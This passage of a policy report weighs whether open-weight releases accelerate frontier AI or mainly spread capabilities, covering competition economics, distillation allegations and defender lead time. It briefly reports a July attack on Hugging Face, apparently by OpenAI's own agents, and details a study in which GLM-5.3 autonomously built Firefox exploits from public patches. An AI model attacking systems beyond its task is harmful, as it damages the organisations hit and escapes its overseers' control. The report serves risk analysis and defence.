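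Meta responded most directly. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in late January that DeepSeek had done several novel things and that Meta hoped to use some of its advances. Meta was not leading in reasoning models at the time, so borrowing from DeepSeek would first have helped it catch up.

R1 could still have affected models that companies began later in 2025. A frightened board might have approved a larger training run, or researchers might have abandoned a slower project. Nobody has published the internal records that would show this, and comparing progress before and after R1 wouldn't isolate its effect, because reasoning models were already improving quickly.

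Public responses to GLM-5.3 varied. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August 2026, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such cyber skills would probably make the threats facing defenders grow faster. His warning was about attackers, and he did not announce faster work at OpenAI. Axios reported at the time of the launch that some American laboratories were slowing their releases because of security risks.

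Interconnects argues that competition between so many laboratories creates the race that people in the industry fear. It estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. It notes that the American companies could wait because demand for their models remained enormous. If that demand weakened, they might shorten their testing. Customers would then get the models sooner, and the companies would have less time to find faults, but the models would not be finished any sooner.

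An earlier launch can still speed up later development. Interconnects suggests that if improving a model depends on data from its users, companies that release quickly will collect that data sooner. A closed developer that launches a model two months sooner might therefore finish its next one slightly earlier. The time saved would depend on how much the company learns from users that it couldn't learn from its own staff, which companies don't publish.

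### Open models as tools and starting points

AI researchers also use AI models to write code, run experiments and train other models. An open-weight model could bring the next capability forward if it made the researchers closest to developing it more productive. A study could test this by comparing similar research projects with and without the open model, where the researchers without it could use whatever else their laboratory had.

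Some evidence suggests that open models are good enough to be useful. PostTrainBench tests whether a model can do post-training research by running experiments and improving another model. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that when GLM-5.2 came out, it led all models on the test. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai itself claimed only that GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked open model. In Z.ai's August table, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and the best model scored 41.8.

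Interconnects reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release. They liked that it was fast and that nobody could change the model while they were working with it. Some made it faster by running it on their own clusters. This is an anecdote from one newsletter, which does not name the researchers' employers or claim that they finished anything sooner.

These advantages mostly disappear for a laboratory that owns a stronger model, because it can run that model on its own chips, keep a version unchanged for as long as it likes, and remove any safeguards that get in the way. An open model might still be cheaper for routine jobs, or useful as a second opinion from a system with different training, but neither benefit seems likely to save the laboratory months. Researchers elsewhere gain more, but they are further from developing the next capability.

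Open weights can also be the starting point for a new model. GLM-5.3 is an example of how much post-training can add to an existing base. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of difficult command-line tasks, and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June under a licence that allowed modification, so another company could have attempted a similar improvement without paying to train the base model.

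That company would have needed far more than the weights. Z.ai used agents to build many of the simulated workspaces where it trained GLM-5.3, because its developers couldn't build enough by hand. A separate grader then checked the model's work. Closed laboratories have the same kinds of resources and start from stronger base models. An outsider is therefore more likely to beat the best existing results in a narrow field where it has data that no AI laboratory can get, such as a chemical company's decades of fault records. There seems to be no well-documented case of an open language model becoming the first system to do something in this way, but a company that managed it might keep quiet for commercial reasons.

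### What the weights add to the technical report

Developers often publish weights, a technical report and software together, and people who argue about open releases tend to credit the weights with the effects of all three. A leading laboratory can learn a method from the report alone. Chen was commenting on ideas in DeepSeek's research paper, and Meta could read about the ideas it hoped to borrow. Z.ai's training software, slime, is also open source, and people can use it without downloading any version of GLM.

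The files released with the weights reveal some of the design. SemiAnalysis took the structure of GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's configuration file, which lists 78 layers and 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Researchers can also test whether a model performs as well as its report claims, which may persuade a rival to try the method sooner. But the files don't contain the reward system, and Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3.

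Published methods have advanced the frontier without any release of weights at the scale people now debate. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design the following year.

A developer that publishes a detailed report but keeps the weights closed could therefore give rivals most of the help they would get from a full release, while giving far fewer people the capability. Publishing the weights with little explanation would spread the capability more widely but help rivals less. Either choice would keep most of the pressure on rivals, since a strong closed model can also alarm them.

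## How open release changes the incentive to fund frontier research

Companies pay for frontier training because they expect to earn the money back. An open release can weaken that expectation even if nobody learns anything from the weights, because customers may stop paying for what they can get more cheaply elsewhere. Much of the argument about this goes back to Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in which he asked whether openness makes AI develop faster.

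### Wide use now, research later

Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. He argued that in the short term, openness mainly speeds up the spread of existing techniques. One person's use of a program doesn't limit anyone else's, so sharing it costs little and lets more people benefit. He expected the effect to be small because the leading companies already published most of their work. They publish much less now, so an open release probably does more to spread techniques today than it did then.

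Bostrom's medium term is long enough for researchers to finish new work and put it to practical use. Over that period, openness also changes how much research funders can expect to earn. Here he drew on an economic tradition that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 work. Once an invention exists, society benefits most in the short run if everyone can have it for the cost of making a copy. But an inventor who charges only that much can't recover the cost of inventing. A temporary monopoly keeps some people from using the invention, but its profits pay for the next one. Economists call wide use now "static efficiency" and continued invention "dynamic efficiency".

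Companies have reasons to fund research besides monopoly profit. Bostrom pointed out that rivals need time to copy an idea, so the inventor has a head start even without secrets or patents. A company can also give away software and sell support for it, or hire better researchers because it lets them publish. Openness also removes some costs, since fewer people duplicate each other's work or negotiate over patents. Bostrom concluded that nobody could say in general whether a rule favouring openness would speed up or slow down research.

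Open-weight developers rely on several of these other rewards. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, and its licence lets it negotiate with large companies that want to host the model. According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories began releasing models openly because they needed adoption, attention and feedback.

### What a shorter lead does to a budget

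An invented example shows why the effect on closed developers could go either way. A company is deciding whether to spend $300 million on training a model that it can sell for twelve months. It earns $40 million a month after running costs until an open-weight model catches up, and $5 million a month after that. If its lead lasts L months, it earns, in millions of dollars,

40L + 5(12 − L)

The company could also spend $400 million on a better model, which open-weight developers would take longer to match.

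| Situation | Result of spending $300 million | Result of spending $400 million | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers are slow | 10-month lead, $110 million profit | 12-month lead, $80 million profit | Spend $300 million |
| They are fast, but extra spending buys a long lead | 4-month lead, $100 million loss | 10-month lead, $10 million profit | Spend $400 million |
| They are fast, and extra spending buys less | 4-month lead, $100 million loss | 8-month lead, $60 million loss | Train nothing |

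Faster competition makes the company spend more in one case and give up in the other, and its profit falls in both. Even in the case where it spends more, the company has only $10 million left for its next model instead of $110 million, so it has to rely more on investors. Open competition could therefore bring one capability forward and delay the next one.

Extra spending probably buys some lead, since Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the differences in performance at the frontier. Nobody outside the companies knows how many months of lead an extra $100 million buys, or how far earnings fall once that lead ends.

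### A rule for everyone and a choice by one developer

A law requiring every developer to publish its weights would cut every company's expected lead almost to zero, whereas one developer's decision to publish leaves the others free to keep their models closed. Bostrom therefore thought that a single developer opening its work for altruistic reasons was more likely to speed up progress than a general rule. He assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the money it gave up on something that had no effect on technology.

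Giving inventions away can reduce the total amount of research. Saint-Paul (2002), in *Growth Effects of non Proprietary Innovation*, modelled an economy in which companies invent for profit and philanthropists give their inventions away. The free inventions raise growth at first, but they also compete with the companies' products, which makes inventing for profit less attractive. Suppose companies make ten inventions a year and a philanthropist adds two. If the companies respond by abandoning three of theirs, the total falls from ten to nine.

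Saint-Paul found that the harm is greater if philanthropists draw people away from other productive work, if free products suit customers less well, or if philanthropists sometimes duplicate products that companies already sell. An open-weight model that trails the frontier is close to this last case, because it takes customers from the closed model it has matched without adding a new capability.

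Saint-Paul's result holds only for some parameter values, and Bostrom notes that other economists have criticised it. Most open-weight developers are companies that hope to profit, so they may invest more when their models succeed. The result therefore shows that a free release can slow innovation, but not how often this happens.

Bostrom thought it plausible that one developer's openness would speed up progress, especially in research on theory or better methods. He made an exception for products that compete directly with commercial ones. Published weights are nearly such a product, because a hosting company can start selling access to them the same day. His view therefore applies better to technical reports than to weights.

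### A closer race

Bostrom also argued that openness would bring competing developers closer together. If they all have the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front. A leader that slows down is then more likely to lose its place. In his example, a safety measure takes six months to build after the rest of the system works. A developer with an eight-month lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead could not. A close race would also discourage safety measures that make a system less effective, such as one that made it run a hundred times slower. As the number of competitors grows, so does the chance that at least one of them will proceed without adequate safeguards.

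He used a simple model to show why shared ideas help small groups. Suppose building an advanced AI requires k key ideas, and each idea occurs to researchers at a rate of r per person per year. A group of n people who work for y years without outside help finds all of them with probability

(1 − e^(−rny))^k

With a rate of 0.1, a group of ten has a 63% chance of finding any particular idea within a year, while one person working alone has just under a 10% chance. If the AI needs five ideas, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the individual to find them all. If four of the five are already public, the group is only about seven times as likely to find the fifth.

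Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Publishing ideas doesn't close that gap, so openness should tighten the race less than the model suggests.

The leading closed companies are under more pressure from each other than from open-weight developers, who are usually further behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current period, which began with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days in the one before that. These figures measure the time between launches, so they don't show that the companies trained each model faster.

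Open-weight developers would matter more to the race if the closed companies agreed to slow down together. The agreement could hold for some months before an open-weight model caught up. After that, the closed companies would lose customers with each extra month of delay, and might lose the lead.

### Prices, revenue and investment

Open-weight models have given customers a cheaper option. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The chief executive of the software company Kong says that use of open-weight models surged in the second quarter of 2026 because the flagship models were too expensive. Neither is neutral, since Mozilla campaigns for open models and Kong sells companies software for managing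 access to AI models.

Some usage figures support them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's API was processing at the end of March. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figures are almost five months apart and a token from a cheap model earns much less than one from an expensive model.

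Closed developers' revenue has still grown quickly. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, when the company put its programming tool Claude Code on general release. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure comes from audited accounts. The first is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, which sells its own model of the company's finances, and the second relies on one unnamed source.

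A closed model may keep many of its customers after an open one matches its test scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combination of tests, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic built around it. The drop from $40 million to $5 million a month in the invented example may therefore be too steep.

Interconnects nevertheless expects open models to slow the frontier. It agrees with Dean Ball of OpenAI, who calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Cheap competition reduces the profits that closed companies can reinvest and lowers investors' long-run expectations of them, which makes it harder to raise money. Interconnects welcomes this, because society would have more time to prepare for new capabilities while existing ones spread further. It doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic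 from being among the most valuable companies. If Interconnects is right, an open release could both increase diffusion and delay the next advance.

Investors react to strong open models, though perhaps not for long. Cloutier and colleagues describe a sharp market fall after DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, followed by a quick recovery in shares tied to AI spending. Gordon (2026) suggested in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Kimi K3 had caused another fall. The article appeared on 17 July, ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so investors were reacting to a cheap, capable competitor that was still closed as well as to the promise of open weights.

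Investment has kept growing. Epoch AI describes the construction of American data centres as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, and expects the leading laboratories to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. This growth doesn't show whether open models have encouraged or discouraged investment, because that depends on how much would have been spent without them. For example, spending might double from $100 billion to $200 billion. Open models would have slowed that growth if spending would have reached $230 billion without them, and sped it up if it would have reached only $170 billion.

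Customer demand and competition between closed companies would have pushed spending up even without open models. As with the responses to R1, only the companies' internal records could show how much open models changed their plans. The evidence supports a fall in prices for routine work, but it doesn't show whether closed companies now spend more or less on frontier research than they otherwise would.

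### Closed models as teachers

Developers of open models also benefit from closed models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, or grade their own model's attempts so that training can reward the good ones. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

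Copying rivals' methods or training on their models' outputs mostly helps a developer catch up. Epoch AI argues that a developer with little compute can do either of these or find new methods faster than its rivals, but that only new methods can put it ahead. A model trained on another model's outputs can occasionally outperform it, and catching up makes it easier to overtake later. But the developer would still have to add something of its own, such as further training by trial and error.

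The savings from distillation can be large on a narrow task. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

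In the earlier example of training costs that fall threefold a year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget needed about 2.1 years to train its own model with capability X. If distillation cut the required compute by a factor of three, the actor would need about 1.1 years. The leader would still reach X on the same date but would have a year less to profit from being first.

### What American companies and officials allege

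In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table gives Anthropic's figures and a rough estimate of how much text each developer obtained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, and the other two estimates assume exchanges of the same length.

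| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted | Text obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | 100 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools and computers, vision | 26 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers | 1 billion tokens |

For comparison, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. On this estimate, MiniMax and Moonshot had more than enough tokens to copy Claude's reasoning broadly, while DeepSeek had too few. But the token count is a poor measure of what DeepSeek may have gained, because a grade can be useful even if it is only a few words long.

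Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with the three companies and used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. When TechInformed reported the story, none of the three had responded publicly.

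Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Although a competitor still needs time to train, it can start copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale, which affects the reward for being first.

In an April memorandum, the American government accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Fudan University. On 22 July, six days after the launch of Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched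 between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded when the article was published. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Some public evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude's outputs. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers. This doesn't show that Moonshot used Fable, because K3 could have learned the name from an older Claude model or from Claude's answers on the public web.

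The dates also make it unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3, and a pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Moonshot might still have used Fable for the last stages of training. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Interconnects judged that distillation had contributed relatively little at most.

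A company can distill a competitor's model and keep the result closed, but publishing the weights increases the original developer's loss, because any hosting company can then sell the copied abilities. Closed developers can protect themselves by checking customers more strictly, as Anthropic says it now does for some kinds of account. They can also offer their best models only to selected customers or keep them in-house, but then they lose sales and fewer people can use the new capability.

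## Why earlier arrival and wider access create different risks

When a laboratory trains the first model with some capability, nobody has seen how such a model fails or what people could do with it, but at first only the laboratory's staff can use it. People already know roughly what a model can do if it matches an existing closed model, but once a company publishes its weights, anyone can use it and nobody can take it back. The table compares the risks of the two effects.

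| Question | Acceleration | Diffusion through published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Do people already know the danger? | Often not, because no such system existed before | Mostly, because another system can already do the task |
| How many actors can cause harm? | At first, one developer and anyone it gives access | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
| Can anyone reverse the step? | Partly. The developer can restrict the model or switch it off, but rivals may have learned that the task is possible | No |
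| How long do defenders have? | Less time before the capability first exists | Less time between its first appearance and its wide availability |

These typical cases have exceptions. Diffusion can reveal unknown dangers. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers who don't test a model thoroughly may miss dangerous capabilities, which then come to light only when many people use it. Diffusion through a closed service is also reversible, since Cedar could cut off any of its fifty customers.

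Dunmore's release combines the worst answers in the table. Its record-setting model is open from the first day, so everyone gets an unfamiliar capability at once, and defenders have had no time to prepare.

### Ten holders and a thousand

A simple calculation shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose that every actor with a certain capability has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and that these chances are independent. With n actors, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is

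1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This puts the probability of a disaster at about 1% with ten actors, 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand, even though no individual actor has become more dangerous.

In practice the chances would not be independent, because attackers share methods and use the same software against the same targets. Suppose a disaster is possible only in the one year out of ten when attackers know a method that works. In those years each actor has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so each actor's long-run average is still 0.1% a year. Ten actors still produce at least one disaster in about 1% of years, but a thousand do so in about 10% of years instead of 63%. The average number of disasters is unchanged, because with a thousand actors, a year with a working method has about ten. Shared causes therefore make a disaster-free year more likely, but they also make several disasters more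 likely to happen together, when emergency services are least able to cope.

The assumption of equal skill is even less realistic. If the first ten actors are AI laboratories, they are highly skilled and have a lot to lose. The other 990 might be people who download the weights, most of whom would never try to hurt anyone. Suppose 980 of them pose no risk, and the other ten are criminals who each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The overall yearly probability of a disaster is then about 41%. If the ten criminals are so unskilled that each has only a 0.1% chance, it is about 2%.

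The risk therefore depends less on the total number of users than on how many people want to cause harm and how far the model makes up for the skills they lack. Nobody has reliable figures for either. There is some evidence of interest among criminals. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions don't show that the hackers have attacked anyone with it.

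### How long defenders have

The time to prepare for a new capability runs from its first appearance until people can use it without any developer being able to monitor or refuse them. AISI considers the lag between closed and open models important partly because defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems during this time.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls a similar interval an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but says governments can't keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She argues that they should instead use the buffer to make society more resilient. Many of her suggestions don't involve AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for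 recovery after a major cyberattack and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion. They recommend adaptation alongside access restrictions, which they expect to become less practical as more developers build advanced models.

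The shorter the lag between closed and open-weight models, the less time defenders have to prepare. Suppose, for example, that a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model and that defences against it, starting then, take nine months to build. If an open-weight model matches the closed one after seven months, attackers have two months before the defences are ready. If it does so after four months, they have five. AISI's estimate of the lag for cyber capabilities in 2026 is 4 to 7 months.

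Acceleration can also leave some defenders exposed for longer. Suppose the closed model appears a month earlier, on 1 December, and the open-weight model also arrives a month earlier. Defenders who begin work as soon as they see the capability also finish a month earlier, so the length of their exposure doesn't change. But if a defence is due on a fixed date, such as a hospital's planned replacement of its old computers, the exposure lasts a month longer.

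| Case | Open-weight model arrives | Defences ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen 1 January, seven-month lag | 1 August | 1 October | 2 months |
| First seen 1 January, four-month lag | 1 May | 1 October | 5 months |
| First seen 1 December, seven-month lag, defenders start at first sight | 1 July | 1 September | 2 months |
| First seen 1 December, seven-month lag, defences due on a fixed date | 1 July | 1 October | 3 months |
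| First seen 1 December, open-weight model no earlier, defenders start at first sight | 1 August | 1 September | 1 month |
| An open-weight model is the first to have the capability | 1 January | 1 October | 9 months |

In the fifth case, acceleration helps the defenders. If a closed developer reaches a capability sooner but open-weight developers don't, the lag between them grows and defenders have an extra month to prepare. Defenders can use that month only if they know about the capability, so a developer that keeps it secret for the whole month leaves them no extra time.

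A lasting increase in the pace of progress is worse for defenders than a single early arrival. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months and becomes widely available seven months later. If the same team handles them one at a time and needs nine months for each, the first leaves two months of exposure, the second five and the third eight. Toner similarly doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

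Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, which is why she considers the current lag between closed and open models valuable. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities. In the invented case, a forecast that let defenders start two months early would remove the exposure under a seven-month lag.

A few months' difference in the lag matters most when defences take about as long to build as the lag lasts. If a program's maintainers can fix a weakness in a week, even a four-month lag is long enough. If a country needs five years to build vaccine factories, a seven-month lag is not much better than a four-month one. In practice, defences also arrive gradually, and the most important systems may be safe well before the nine months are up.

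### Firefox's unshipped fixes

A study by Epoch AI shows what can happen once a capability is widely available. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before the updated browser reaches users. During this period, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker who reads a fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.

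In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this without human help. The set-up imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public when that version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it received a few simple tools and an initial instruction, and then worked alone. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

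GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and none of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work.

The $1,000 cost excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for the first attack, though probably much less than the researchers spent in total.

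The published fixes were also not enough by themselves to attack the most recent versions. Each of those attacks needed a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports the model found again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed this flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it. They expect attacks on later versions to be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed, but Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Anthropic had more success with Chrome in a different test. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

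Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview did this kind of work before GLM-5.3. When Anthropic gave it 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built 8 working exploits from them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) covered that result in June, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The two studies set different goals, so their success rates don't show which model is better. A model can add risk without advancing the frontier, because Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, yet its release gave attackers a cheap way to do work that most of them couldn't do before.

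The risk it added is harder to estimate. When Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its publicly available models, they could also build such exploits, so some attackers who could get past a closed model's refusals may already have had part of this ability. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

Firefox also shows how defenders can use preparation time. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, took this as a sign that defenders could finally win (Willison, 2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about four months later. The April fixes must have made Firefox safer, but they did not stop GLM-5.3 from breaking into every version in the study.

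Mozilla has since made attacks through the patch gap harder. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Firefox has released updates more often since September. Ament and colleagues say that both Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. An attacker who starts when a version comes out and needs 48 hours still has about five days before the next one. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, reports that Mozilla also plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at the same time. An attacker who learns of one flaw from a fix would then have fewer clues to the next flaw they need.

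Few organisations can respond as quickly as a browser maker. Axios notes that companies often have to test updates before installing them, and that many updates require shutting systems down for a while. KIberblick reports that Ament and colleagues are especially worried about routers and phones, where updates can take weeks or months to reach users.

### Which risks depend on which effect

Misuse depends mainly on diffusion. A person who wants to attack a hospital's computers needs a model that is good enough for the job, not the best one available. Toner calls limits on this kind of risk "fixed-capability targets", because they concern a particular level of ability, however long ago models first reached it. Restrictions on the largest training runs can delay the first model to reach that level, but they do little afterwards, because training such a model needs less and less hardware.

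Acceleration matters more for failures that nobody has seen before. The first developer to build a system with a given capability has no past accidents to learn from. The July attack on Hugging Face, probably by OpenAI's own agents, was an accident at a company near the frontier, and keeping the weights closed did not prevent it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The risk depends mainly on how capable the best systems are and how well their developers understand them. If a system with this potential arrives a year sooner, researchers have a year less to learn how to control it. Toner says that her case for adaptation doesn't cover this risk. People have often adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument also excludes "frontier targets",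 meaning policies aimed at the most capable systems of the day. She writes that export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but that they are a much more realistic way to limit how many developers can build the largest computing clusters.

Hurried development is also a risk of acceleration. If a release makes rivals train their next models sooner, they may cut short the testing that would have revealed a fault. Bostrom describes this danger in his argument about close races. Wider access alone does not cause it, because using a finished model puts no pressure on the people training the next one. An open release can still contribute indirectly if it takes customers from the leading companies and they respond by rushing.

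These divisions are not strict. If a developer built a system that could escape human control and published its weights, any user could make the mistake that let it escape. Pilz and colleagues expect both accidents and misuse to become more likely as more actors can train dangerous models, partly because larger groups find it harder to coordinate. Acceleration can also increase misuse, because a capability that exists sooner will usually spread sooner.

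### The case for wide access

Wider access also helps defenders, who may outnumber attackers by a wide margin. Hugging Face's security team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after closed services refused to help. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), published on the security blog Schneier on Security, suggests that organisations could one day use AI agents to find and repair flaws in software they buy, without waiting for the seller. Few organisations today can afford a research team to do this.

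In the calculation with a thousand actors, if wide access improved defences enough to halve each actor's chance of causing a disaster, the yearly probability would fall from 63% to 39%. To bring it back to the 1% that ten actors posed, each actor's chance would have to fall a hundredfold. This standard is probably too strict, because a release that multiplies the number of users by a hundred doesn't multiply the number of capable attackers by as much, but better defences would still have to offset the attackers it adds.

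Companies can also equip defenders without giving everyone access. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give selected defenders early access to closed models, and Mozilla's 271 fixes came from such access. These programmes help defenders without helping attackers, but only the defenders a company admits. The argument for open weights is therefore strongest for small organisations, and for defenders whose work a closed service would block because it looks too much like an attack.

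The balance also differs between fields. Once a software company has written a fix, it can send copies to millions of machines at little cost. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could use its better model to find flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

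Supporters of open release also worry about concentration of power. If only a few companies have advanced AI, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and goodwill. Pilz and colleagues describe how an early lead can become permanent, for example when a company builds its model into products that customers find hard to leave. In fields such as financial trading and law, where one side gains by beating the other, even a small advantage in performance can bring large rewards. Open weights give people an alternative, but only one as capable as the best open-weight model, so a company with a better model keeps its lead.

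Strict limits on access could also give governments too much power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy, an international inspection agency and even military confrontation. Those controls have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large enough piece of land. She expects permanent limits on AI to become similarly intrusive and less and less effective. Her objection applies much less to a delay of a few months, which she supports.

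## How release assessments treat the two effects

To assess diffusion, developers and governments usually estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. For acceleration, some developers set thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research, and these thresholds apply even to systems they never release.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

The usual way of estimating marginal risk for open-weight models comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). At the time, two researchers could disagree about a model's risk and both be right, because they were comparing the model with different things. One could show that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and the other could reply that the same information was on the internet.

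Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor also looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

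*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also applied its method to two cases. It found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It found a considerable risk from open image models used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Users could fine-tune these models to depict a particular person, and many of them ran on a phone or laptop.

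The finding on software was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, so the finding is weak evidence about today's models.

Later in 2024 the NTIA (2024), the American government's adviser on telecommunications policy, adopted the same concept in a report on open-weight models. The NTIA counted a risk from these models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already public.

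The baseline matters a great deal. Suppose a developer called Birch publishes a new model, 100 amateurs each use it to try to break into a hospital's computers, and 30 succeed.

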